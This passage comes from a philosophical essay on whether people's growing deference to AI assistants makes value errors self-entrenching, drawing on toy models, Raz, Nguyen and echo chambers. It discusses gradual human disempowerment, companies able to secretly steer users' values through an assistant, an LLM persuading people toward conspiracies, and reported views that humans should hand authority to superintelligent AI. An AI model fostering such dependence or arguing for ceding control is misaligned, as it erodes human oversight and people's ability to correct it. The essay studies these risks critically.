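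Even then, an error that appears while the disposition is fading may be partly corrected, and how much depends on how quickly the disposition fades. Suppose that a town starts at $c = 0.3$, just below the tipping point, and that the assistant has no influence on its values. If $c$ changes by the full amount of the expression at each step, about 84% of the error stays forever. If $c$ changes a tenth as fast, only about 18% stays, because people have more time to learn before they lose the readiness to do so.

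With a little restoration ($g = 0.01$), the tipping point drops to about 0.36, and a town below it settles near $c = 0.03$ instead of falling to zero. Errors there have a half-life of about 1,000 steps. An observer could easily mistake such a town for one with no disposition at all, but its errors do eventually shrink. Once $g$ is above about 0.0325, the low state disappears and every town returns to full readiness.

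The restoration can be temporary. If it stays high enough for long enough to carry a town above 0.4, the town will complete the recovery without it. A few years of help might therefore undo a loss that would otherwise be permanent. Finding out whether anything in real life provides that much help would require studies of how people respond to AI.

The extension can't show that Birch is beyond recovery, because it assumes a tipping point. If $c$ instead rose at a rate proportional to $1 - c$, every town would recover without outside help. Sahoo (2026) makes a similar assumption about institutions in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposing a critical level below which people can no longer feasibly rebuild their capacity to contest AI's decisions. In his simulation, institutions reach that level within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with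 safeguards such as procedures for challenging decisions. These estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that such a level exists, which the simulation can't test because it is built on that assumption.

### Slow correction is not the same as none

These models have no natural unit of time, but if a step is a month, an error in Alder at $w = 0.1$ and under AI influence would halve in just under three years. At $w = 0.01$ it would take more than 23 years, and in the low state with a little restoration it would take about 84. Without restoration, a town below the tipping point would eventually have errors that never halved.

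A wait of 23 years may be too long to help a parent in a care home, so the later-correction claim stays serious even if the disposition never quite disappears. The self-entrenchment claim is much weaker if small amounts of restoration continue. The claim that losing the disposition is worse in kind is also harder to defend when $w$ is merely low, because the half-life rises smoothly as $w$ falls. Alder and Birch then differ only in how fast they learn. They differ in kind only if $w$ reaches zero or the town passes a tipping point.

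The equations also don't include the reason $w$ is low, so any value change that lowers $w$ by the same amount lengthens the half-life equally. This would include a change in a first-order value, such as a love of harmony so strong that nobody wants to complain. A change in an agency value that left $w$ the same would not affect how long errors last.

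## Whether ordinary value changes entrench themselves too

Premise 2 is that a change in a first-order value leaves the disposition to contest AI in place. This is doubtful if many first-order values slow correction, as a love of harmony might. Line 6 would then be doubtful too, because losing the disposition can be worse in kind than other changes only if people can still undo those other changes.

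### Approving of what one has come to value

The broadest objection to premise 2 is that people judge any value change by the values they hold at the time, which afterwards include the new one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew gives the example of deciding whether to adopt a child. Before adopting, he might prefer to stay child-free, and afterwards he might rank being a parent higher. At each time, he would be content with his current ranking. If such contentment is enough to entrench a value, every value change entrenches itself, and what happened in Birch is not a special case.

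But people judge a change by the values they kept as well as by the new one. A man in Alder who has come to prize a spotless house above company still likes company, so he may notice that his friends have stopped dropping in and count that against the change.

Some feedback also reaches people whatever their standards are. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, borrows the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people try out specific goals and learn from how life goes under them. Interest and enjoyment suggest that a goal fits, while boredom and misery suggest that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of working up the difficulty scale, and his climbing days filled with exhaustion and dread. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them delicately, and came home feeling restored. Judged by the difficulty scale alone, he should have responded to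 failure by training harder, and switching was a kind of giving up, but he was miserable enough to do it anyway.

So people with new tastes are biased in favour of those tastes at the second step of correction, which is judging the change bad. But argument, regret or a bad outcome can still change their minds. A spendthrift who approves of spending will still find out what it's like to have a broken-down car and no money to fix it. In Birch, by contrast, the third step fails outright. This weak kind of self-approval therefore doesn't remove the asymmetry, though some first-order changes do far more than bias a judgment.

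### Creeds that treat doubt as disloyalty

Suppose a woman joins a church that tells its members to fast and teaches that doubting the value of fasting is disloyal to God. Fasting makes her ill. She notices, and may even conclude that fasting is bad for her, but she treats that conclusion as a temptation she has no right to entertain. Her correction process stops at the third step, as in Birch.

*Philosophy of Devotion*, a book by the philosopher Paul Katsafanas, describes what it means to treat a value as sacred in this way. People who do so refuse to trade the value off against ordinary ones. They think it wrong even to contemplate such a trade, which blocks the third step. Rational considerations cannot disrupt their commitment, which blocks the second step.

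An earlier paper, *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas 2019), describes a case which shows that even a terrible outcome may not change a person's mind. Charles Freeman, a nineteenth-century farmer and mail carrier in Massachusetts, killed his sleeping daughter because he believed that God was testing him as God had tested Abraham. He expected her to come back to life by morning and, when she didn't, on the third day. When the third day passed, he wasn't troubled at all, because he took "day" in its scriptural sense and didn't know how long such a day was.

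Katsafanas is astonished by how localised the defect is in fanatics. They can weigh evidence and draw sensible conclusions on most subjects but are fixed in one area, or even on one point. Freeman was calm, and his point about the word "day" was rather clever. His commitment was therefore self-entrenching, but the later-correction claim was not true of him, since he could presumably still have learned that he was wrong about his crops.

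A commitment that resists reconsideration needn't be a mistake either. *Philosophy of Devotion* defends treating some values as sacred by arguing that a life of meaningful, sustained commitment depends on it. A mother who refuses to discuss what price she would put on her son's safety isn't a fanatic. Her refusal would obstruct correction only if she would reject the value on informed reflection, which few mothers would do.

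### Discrediting the critics in advance

A group can also make its values hard to correct by teaching members whom to believe. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear certain relevant voices, perhaps only because they get their news from friends who think alike. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them, and they must share core beliefs that support this distrust in order to belong.

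A bubble blocks noticing, so telling people what they have missed can be enough to burst it. The same information may have no effect in an echo chamber, or may make things worse, because an echo chamber blocks judging. It may also block the last step, being heard, because the other members stop treating anyone who openly disagrees with the core beliefs as one of them, and then discount what she says.

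The values involved can be domestic. Nguyen believes he has seen echo chambers form around diets, exercise programmes and philosophies of child-rearing. For example, a parents' group might come to prize strict obedience. Its leader might tell a mother new to the group that, because schools want children to be soft, teachers will say hers look frightened. If a teacher does say this in the autumn, the leader's prediction will have come true.

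This is a case of what *Evidential Preemption* (Begby 2021) describes, where a speaker mentions the evidence against a claim before the audience meets it, while still asserting the claim. *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) sets out two of Begby's arguments that this can make it rational to discount the evidence later. The first is that if we are right to trust a speaker's claim, we are also right to trust her assessment of all the evidence about it, including the evidence her opponents will bring up. The second is that the more we expected a piece of evidence, the less it should change our beliefs.

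Some invented numbers show how the second argument works. Suppose the mother starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the method harms children. Without the leader's warning, she would expect a teacher to call her children frightened with probability 0.8 if the method is harmful and 0.2 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the teacher's remark would raise her estimate of the chance of harm to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5.$$

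After the warning, she expects the remark with probability 0.8 whether or not the method is harmful, so her estimate stays at 20%. If she also believes that hostile teachers are even more likely to complain when the method works, say with probability 0.95, the remark lowers her estimate to about 17%. Nguyen calls this last effect disagreement-reinforcement and says every plausible real echo chamber he has come across includes some version of it.

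Butzer denies that the warning by itself gives anyone a reason to dismiss disagreement. If a stranger tells me that it is 2 PM but that others may say it is 4 PM, I should trust him less than if he had just told me the time. If a professor of constitutional law warns me that others will disagree about a Supreme Court decision, I may have good reason to ignore people in a bar, but only because I already had reason to think the professor knew more than they did. The warning wouldn't entitle me to ignore an equally eminent scholar. By this reasoning, the mother's new probabilities are sensible only if she already had good reason to trust the leader over the teachers.

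Butzer accepts that the technique often works as rhetoric. This matters more for the argument about AI, because correction depends on how people actually respond to evidence. Still, if he is right, a critic as credible as the leader ought to shake a careful member's confidence, which gives her a way out. Nguyen is less hopeful. As long as trusted insiders say that outsiders are unreliable, members' trust in insiders and distrust of outsiders reinforce each other, and no outsider will seem as credible as the leader.

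It is hard to say how common echo chambers are. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have defined "echo chamber" and "bubble" in many different ways, so their findings are sometimes impossible to compare. In several studies, researchers have dismissed the worry about echo chambers because most people read news from across the political spectrum. As Nguyen points out, this is evidence only against bubbles, since members of an echo chamber could read the other side's newspapers every day and believe nothing in them.

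### Seeing the error and failing to act on it

An addiction can begin as an ordinary change in what someone enjoys. A man takes up betting on horses, comes to love it and loses his savings. He notices what has happened, thinks it is bad and never doubts that he is entitled to stop, but he keeps betting. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he fails at the fourth step of correction, which is acting.

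How firmly addiction blocks this step is disputed. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, quotes the philosopher Hanna Pickard's summary of the view that addicts are simply compelled: if people could stop they would, but they can't, "which is why they don't". White rejects the comparable view that persuasive design in smartphones and targeted advertising takes control of users' attention. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of viewers clicked on them, and fewer than 1% do today. This evidence concerns advertising and doesn't settle what happens to someone addicted to heroin or horses. But it is a reason to ask whether people who say they can't stop also don't much want to, in which case the failure lies partly in judging.

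The gambler also exposes a gap in the argument. He is still disposed to contest, and may argue with his betting app more than anyone in Alder argues with the assistant. Premise 2 is therefore true of him, yet he doesn't recover. Premise 1 makes the disposition necessary for reliable correction, but it may not be enough, so premise 2 alone doesn't support line 6's claim that people can still undo ordinary changes.

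The same gap appears on a larger scale when people build institutions around a value. Nguyen draws an example from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, some concentrated on research, some on corporate work and some on serving poor communities. To choose between them, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career.

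The ranking formula gave most weight to the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that stuck to a mission the formula did not measure fell in the rankings and promptly lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their original missions. Some administrators may have disliked the rankings as much as ever and objected to them. Correction still failed in their case, because their objections were not heard and any school that acted on them alone would have lost donations and applicants.

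The students' case is different, because most of them seem to have come to care about the rankings directly. This can happen without incentives. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. It originally published the index with a long report describing the ranking as a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments mostly ignored the report and became intensely interested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

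### Metrics that narrow attention

Nguyen calls what happened to the law students *value capture*. People start with rich or still unformed values, an institution or device gives them a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. A relative of his went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners because they hadn't yet met the day's target.

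Value capture can lead to *value collapse*, in which people also lose touch with what might have shown them that the simplified value was too narrow. On Nguyen's account, as White sets it out, values direct attention, and an explicit value, such as a step count, draws a sharp boundary around what deserves it. Most of the experiences that would lead someone to improve the value fall outside that boundary, so the person has no motive to attend to them and doesn't find out what the value leaves out. In a talk abstract on the subject (University of Oslo, *C. Thi Nguyen*, 2022), Nguyen adds that making a value explicit presents it as finished, as if we had nothing more to learn from the world about what matters.

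Value collapse blocks the first step, noticing. The friends can't regret missing an opera they never considered worth hearing. But the block is partial. White thinks it becomes increasingly unlikely, but never impossible, for people in this condition to broaden their values. He supports the link between values and attention with an experiment in which people learned to associate a colour with money. The colour later slowed their search for something else, even though it was no longer relevant to the task. White admits that a small cash reward is not quite the same as a value, and that a laboratory task is very unlike life online. The friends may also notice sore knees even though they don't notice what they miss by skipping the opera, but Nguyen says some people keep chasing steps even then.

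Nora Ammann applies value collapse to AI. Creatures with limited minds rarely describe their values correctly at first, so they need what the philosopher William Wimsatt called an *error metabolism*, a way of noticing mistakes and using them to improve. Grade point averages, for instance, lead teachers and students to focus on what grades measure. Curiosity and civic duty are harder to measure, and a school that stops looking for them may not notice that it has lost them.

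Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect in two ways. First, AI pursues an explicit standard more effectively than people do. Someone who reads job applications may come across an unusual one and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI that screens applications by the firm's existing criteria will reject the unusual one more reliably, and nobody will notice the mistake. Second, AI can extend this process to far more of life. In Ammann's example, George asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up. If it recommends only hobbies that suit his current values, he is less likely to discover that he could love something very different.

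For Ammann, the harm lies in obstructing legitimate value change, where legitimacy depends on how far people determine the change themselves. A person might develop a new value, replace an old one, or refine one. For example, someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things might come to think it also forbids misleading people with true ones. Ammann argues that blocking such changes limits people's freedom to shape their own lives, and cites Mill's observation that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and may be wrong again.

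This argument is about what AI is likely to do, and it includes no measurements of how much AI has done so far. Ammann also acknowledges that explicit values don't always narrow attention, and that people might design AI to help them refine their values. If the mechanism operates, it affects even people who are fully prepared to contest AI. George might argue with his assistant about every hobby it suggests and still never hear of the ones it left out.

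### Whether the deepest values should change at all

One published reply to Ammann rejects the idea that value change needs protecting. It distinguishes *terminal values*, which people hold for their own sake, from *instrumental values*, which serve the terminal ones. On this view, Ammann's examples involve only instrumental values. Someone's opinions about how to organise society may rightly change, but only because a deeper value determines how they should change. We don't want to change or lose our terminal values, so we should aim to work out what they are and keep them fixed.

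If this is right, readiness to revise one's deepest values looks more like a danger than a safeguard. Ammann replies in the same series that the theory doesn't explain any value change, because someone can always invent a deeper, fixed value to fit it. Suppose I want a yellow box because I think it contains chocolates, and lose interest when I find it empty. My unchanged liking for chocolate explains the change. But I could also explain a change in my liking for chocolate by a fixed desire for tasty food, and a change in that desire by a fixed desire for pleasure. Ammann adds that people meet situations they have never imagined, and can't already have held even a hidden value about them.

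People who are unconvinced by this still have reason to care about correction. The reply includes the concession that real people's values drift and that they often confuse terminal values with instrumental ones. So they will sometimes lose a value they would want to keep, or hold on to a mere habit because they think it is fundamental. Somebody has to notice and object for either mistake to be corrected, so keeping people's terminal values fixed takes a good deal of correction.

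According to the reply, some values about how other values should change are also terminal. A view about who may dispute an AI's advice could well be one of these, so someone who believes in fixed terminal values might agree with the defenders of line 6 that losing such a value is especially serious.

### Disputing every correction

The disposition to contest can protect errors as well as help people correct them. Pizzagate was a conspiracy theory, popular on an online forum, that a pizza restaurant housed a child sex trafficking ring connected with Hillary Clinton. Nguyen recounts how Edgar Welch, a member of the forum, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate. He found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other members decided that Welch was a paid actor and that the conspirators had staged the event, and this made them more certain of the theory.

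The forum's members disputed newspapers, officials and finally their own investigator. If they used an AI assistant, they would dispute that too, although some conspiracy believers do become less convinced after talking to one. An observer who counted objections would find the forum even readier to contest than Alder, although the forum corrected nothing.

We can't tell whether contesting is corrective from how much the members distrusted others. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe, much as the members did, that most people were corrupt, untrustworthy and out to undermine the truth. Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* makes the same point about closed-mindedness, which can be a virtue in a society full of propaganda. But many echo chambers describe the outside world as that kind of society.

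A better test is whether people contest in response to reasons. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, holds that people are obliged to form and update beliefs on the evidence available to them, unless something defeats it, and that resisting easily available evidence is a malfunction. The disposition to contest already includes a version of this condition, since it is defined as a readiness to object "when there is reason to".

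But the condition has to be fairly weak. If people counted as responsive to reasons only when they reached the right answer, premise 1 would be close to a tautology. That standard would also exclude most of Alder, where people are often stubborn and sometimes wrong. A weaker condition is that some evidence or argument people could realistically encounter would lead them to drop the objection. Welch satisfied this condition, because although his way of checking was criminal and dangerous, he was prepared to find nothing and accepted what he found. The rest of the forum seems not to have satisfied it, because they had an explanation ready for any result.

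By this test, some people who become more deferential to AI may lose only a habit of rejecting every correction, and their values might improve. Others would lose a readiness to object that had served them well. If a survey found that people argue less with AI, researchers would also need to ask what those people used to argue about, and what settled those arguments, to tell the two groups apart.

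### What makes some value changes harder to undo

So Premise 2 is false as a general claim about first-order values, though it is true of a great many changes in taste and priority. The exceptions differ in which step of correction fails and in what people can still correct.

| Case | Step that fails | What people can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Creed that forbids doubt | Judging it bad, or thinking oneself entitled to object | Whatever the creed doesn't cover |
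| Echo chamber | Judging it bad and being heard | Matters on which members still trust outsiders |
| Addiction | Acting | Most other values, until the addiction takes over daily life |
| Law school rankings | Acting and being heard | Practices that don't affect a school's rank |
| Value collapse | Noticing | Values that the metric doesn't touch |
| Deference in Birch | Thinking oneself entitled to object | Matters that people don't take to the assistant |

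Defenders of the argument about AI can count the first two rows, the creed and the echo chamber, as support for the claim that agency values are special. A rule that members mustn't doubt and a rule about whose word counts are both views about who should judge, which makes them agency values. Without the rule against doubt, the church's members could reconsider fasting like anything else. On this reading, people struggle to correct the first-order values only because an agency value comes with them.

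This treatment doesn't work for the other three rows. The gambler has no objectionable views about who should judge, and neither do the law school administrators. The tourists with Fitbits never thought they had no right to go to the opera. The damage in these cases comes from a craving, a set of incentives and narrowed attention, respectively.

Whether a value change entrenches itself therefore seems to depend on how the value affects correction, whatever the value is about. This fits the earlier model, in which a change made errors last only through its effect on how fast people learn from experience. Line 6 still holds if it is amended to say that losing the disposition to contest AI is worse in kind than changes that leave every step of correction working, and that it belongs to the same class as some addictions, metrics and creeds. Agency values are the clearest members of that class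 because their content concerns correction. A belief that one may not object is directly about the third step, whereas a love of betting or step counts interferes with correction only through its effects.

The best reply on behalf of agency values is that most of the other blocks are local. Freeman was fixed on a single point, and people who have given up opera for their step count can still change their minds about money or religion. People in Birch ask the same assistant about money, schools, health and parents, so a single belief about who may object stops them from correcting any of these views, or their reliance on the assistant. People with a local block also still practice objecting elsewhere, and might one day use that practice on the subject they have avoided.

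This reply makes a strong case that Birch is worse off than a town of enthusiastic step-counters. But the breadth comes as much from how many subjects people consult the assistant about as from the kind of value they have lost. If people in Birch consulted it only about boilers and tax, the same deference would do much less harm than a creed that governs food, marriage, work and friendship and forbids doubt about any of them.

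## Whether AI or outsiders could do the correcting instead

If the assistant in Birch began telling people that they owed their parents more time, the care home would probably be full of visitors within two weeks. People in Alder would still be arguing about the advice months later. Critics of the argument about AI can therefore object that deference is close to the opposite of rigidity. No evidence could change Charles Freeman's mind, but people in Birch change their values whenever the assistant changes its advice. On this view, Birch's values can still be corrected, but by the assistant, the company that runs it, or somebody who supervises both.

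Supporters of this objection dispute the claim about later correction, but they can accept that the deference itself is permanent. In the earlier hypothetical, county inspectors reversed Birch's bad changes while the residents went on deferring to everyone.

The model of Tomašev and colleagues gives an idea of how large the advantage could be. In the model, the assistant's influence made errors last longer because its picture of the user's values contained the same error as the values themselves. Suppose instead that the company finds the error, corrects the assistant's picture and keeps it correct. The error in the user's values then has a half-life of

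$$\frac{\ln 2}{a + w}.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and Birch's $w$ of 0.01, the error halves in about 2.2 steps, compared with 282 if nobody corrects the assistant. If a step is a month, that is a little over two months instead of more than 23 years. Even people who learn nothing from experience recover almost as fast.

### When following an adviser serves one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) why it can be reasonable to follow an authority. Under his *normal justification thesis*, one person normally has authority over another who would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by weighing those reasons herself. The directive then replaces her own weighing.

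Suppose Ruth answers tax questions correctly 70% of the time and the assistant 90% of the time. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she always acts on her own view and is right only 70% of the time. To benefit from its greater accuracy, she has to follow its advice even when it looks wrong to her.

Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Ruth might have good reason to follow the assistant on tax but not on geriatric care. Raz also excludes matters on which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Most people would include choosing a husband among these, and some would include deciding what they owe their parents.

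In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's idea from action to belief. She argues that we are justified in taking a belief on someone's authority if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out ourselves. In a second version, we judge instead that the belief is more likely to survive our own conscientious reflection.

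That second version fits the objection well, because correction reverses changes that people would reject on informed reflection. If an assistant could predict what Ruth would conclude about her father after a year of careful thought, it could tell her the conclusion now. Zagzebski's account still requires Ruth to judge for herself that the assistant is reliable. People in Birch may have judged it reliable long ago, when they were asking about boilers and tax, and never reconsidered when they started asking about their parents.

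### Correction by conversation

AI can change beliefs that people hold stubbornly. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. In 2025, Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, to test whether the effect depended on people's attitude to AI. The conversations worked about equally well either way.

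These participants began by disagreeing with the AI and gave reasons that it had to answer, rather than deferring to it. So the results are better evidence for Alder's way of changing its mind than for Birch's.

A 2026 follow-up by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, used theories that participants were unsure about. When told to argue for a theory, GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered belief when told to argue against one. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive in favour of conspiracies. Both safeguards depend on somebody knowing which claims are accurate. People can check factual claims about an alleged conspiracy, but they can't look up the answer to a question of values, such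 as what a son owes his mother.

Developers could also build an assistant that invites objection. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes agents that ask Socratic questions instead of steering people towards choices that someone else thinks good for them. He doesn't think people can simply refuse AI's help, because they keep facing more choices than they can handle, and those who go without AI may have to compete with people who use it.

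If such an assistant advised people in Birch to argue with it, they would presumably take the advice. At first they would object only because they were told to, but children who ask questions because a teacher told them to sometimes keep asking after the teacher has left. If residents did the same, deferring to the assistant would have led them to stop deferring, contrary to the self-entrenchment claim. On the other hand, they might produce one objection a day, as instructed, and accept whatever the assistant replied.

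### Telling when the adviser is wrong

Whoever does the correcting has to be able to find the errors. Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and large ones helps to show when a deferential person could do this. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The mistake may be tiny, but it is clear at a glance. A total that is wrong by several thousand may look normal, and only repeating the whole sum would reveal the mistake. People who follow an authority can therefore reject its clear mistakes without redoing its reasoning, but they will miss large mistakes that aren't clear.

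Birch's residents would catch a clear mistake in a single answer. If the assistant told a family to leave a confused old man alone with a gas stove, even the most deferential resident would probably hesitate. But the drift in family duty came from thousands of answers that were each sensible, so residents had no clear mistake to catch.

The company is not obviously in a better position. It would normally learn about bad advice from complaints, poor ratings and cancelled subscriptions, but it gets none of these from Birch. It also could not detect the error from people's choices. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a record of preferences looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. The paper proposes that AI systems and institutions use richer models of value that include people's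 reasons, which should help to distinguish a change that people would endorse on reflection from one caused by drift or manipulation. A corrector in Birch would need something close to this, but the paper describes the approach as still mostly theoretical.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath raised a more basic difficulty in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but any test of a supposed moral expert's answers relies on our own moral judgment. An assistant's record on boilers therefore gives Birch little evidence of its reliability on family duty. Informed reflection by the people concerned would provide a check of sorts, but someone has to get them to reflect without handing the task to the assistant.

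Other critics of moral deference think something is missing even if the adviser is right. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that morality requires understanding why an action is right or wrong, as well as knowing that it is. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and believes the friend's answer that it is wrong. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why and would have trouble working out what follows for leather shoes or a starving hunter. Hills thinks testimony can't simply pass on this ability to give reasons and apply them to new cases.

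David Enoch replied in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that other people bear the risk of our moral mistakes. If I know that a friend judges better than I do whether a war is justified, insisting on my own judgment makes me more likely to support a wrong done to others. Enoch accepts that moral understanding is valuable, but denies that I may endanger people to get it. An old man in Birch's care home might agree, since he would presumably prefer a daughter who visits because the assistant told her to over one who hasn't come yet because she is still working out her reasons.

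Hills's point doesn't by itself defeat the objection about outside correction, because a change that residents would reject is by definition corrected once it is reversed, whether or not they understand why. But understanding also helps people detect the assistant's mistakes, since those who know only its past verdicts have little to compare the next one with.

### A thousand people and one assistant

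Suppose that the town council issues new guidance on caring for parents, and the guidance has a serious fault. A thousand people read it, and each has a 1% chance of spotting the fault independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose that everyone instead asks the same assistant, which misses the fault 20% of the time. In one case out of five, nobody spots it.

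A justification for deferring to AI can hold for each person but fail for the group as a whole. The assistant is 80 times as likely as any single reader to find the fault, so by Raz's test each reader has good reason to rely on it. But if all the readers rely on it and stop looking for themselves, the town becomes about 4,600 times as likely to miss the fault.

Real people's judgments are never quite independent of each other. If there were a 5% chance that no one in town could see the fault, perhaps because they all grew up with the same ideas about families, even a thousand careful readers would miss it at least 5% of the time. Even so, 5% is only a quarter of the assistant's failure rate.

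In this example, the assistant does harm only because people stop checking for themselves. If the thousand readers kept checking too, and their misses were unrelated to the assistant's, the fault would go unnoticed in only about one in 116,000 cases. Consulting several assistants would also help, but the town would need seven fully independent ones to do better than its thousand readers, and assistants that learned from much the same text may well miss the same faults.

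Even if someone spots the fault, it may not be corrected. In Birch, a woman who finds it will tell her neighbours, and they will ask the assistant whether she is right. An assistant that missed the fault the first time will probably miss it again and tell them she is mistaken. A busy council may also take a lone objector for a crank. Suppose the council acts only if at least five people independently report the fault. The table gives the chances for different numbers of people who still check for themselves.

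| People who still check | Chance that someone spots the fault | Chance that at least five do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 300 | 95% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.3% |

When the number of checkers falls from 1,000 to 300, someone still almost always notices, but the council rarely hears from enough people to act. A town could therefore lose most of its ability to correct errors while plenty of its residents still argued with the assistant. The threshold of five is invented, and a council that took every complaint seriously would need far fewer checkers.

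### Who controls the adviser

Birch recovers quickly when the company corrects the assistant, but the company could make the town adopt a bad value equally fast. In the model, if the company holds the assistant's picture at a value it chooses, a user's values settle a fraction $a/(a+w)$ of the way from what experience would teach her to that chosen value. With $a = 0.3$, that is 75% of the way in Alder and 97% in Birch.

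In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including deceptive or non-rational ways of shaping people's beliefs and desires. By this standard, a company that can secretly adjust the assistant's advice on care homes dominates Birch, even if it never does.

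The charge depends on that power to manipulate. As Garnett notes, contemporary republicans treat liberty mainly as an external matter of what others can do to us, so they may have no grounds to object to a wife's deference to a husband who cannot coerce her. If the company could give only honest advice, and outsiders could verify this, Birch's readiness to follow that advice would not be domination in Pettit's sense.

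Pettit also thinks that power over others is acceptable less because people have consented to it than because they can always contest it effectively. Birch seems to meet this standard, since it could contest the company tomorrow and the council would listen. But Birch has no vigilant citizens, whom Pettit thought good laws need to keep working.

Koralus has a similar worry about *nudges*, which are ways of presenting choices that change what people do without removing any options. An employer might enrol staff in a pension by default and let them opt out. He admits that nudges are harder to design than popular books suggest, and cites an analysis that found no evidence for their effects after correcting for publication bias. But he fears that AI could apply nudges so widely that they become a soft form of totalitarianism and inhibit the scattered trial and error through which people learn.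 That learning produced the independent readers in the example of the council's guidance.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

The two best-known developers have published documents on how their assistants should treat users' judgment. Anthropic trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views and to foster independent thinking over reliance on itself. Their reason is much like the shared-error example, in that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They also want to avoid excessive dependence on AI and a "homogenization of views".

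Askell and colleagues allow reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This standard closely resembles the definition of correction, and it would permit a good deal of deference about tax. It is harder to apply to Ruth, who is proud of deferring, because Claude would have to predict whether she would still be proud if she reflected on it, and she does not intend to.

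Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine appropriate human oversight, because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken views or harmful values. This lets authorised people correct the model, but they first have to find something wrong, and they have less evidence if users never complain.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", without control concentrated in a few hands. The 2025 versions also told the assistant not to steer users to pursue an agenda of its own. When OpenAI released one of these versions for anyone to reuse, it also published the test prompts it had used to evaluate its models, so outsiders can check some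 of the models' behaviour against the stated rules.

These rules would have prevented the version of Birch's history in which the company trained the assistant to make arguing feel foolish. They would do less about the version in which people stopped arguing because an honest assistant was right so often, since every answer it gave could comply with both documents.

### The dispute of November 2026

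Leaders of the AI companies recently argued in public about how much people should hand over to much more capable systems. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that Ball said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus. Ball later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and noted that the views were his own. The writer Ruxandra Teslo had already reported similar attitudes in *Handing over humanity* (2026), writing that many people in San Francisco regard control by a benevolent AI as one of the better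 outcomes.

On November 25, Mills (2026) connected the debate to Anthropic in an Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if AI has clearly proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that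 Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

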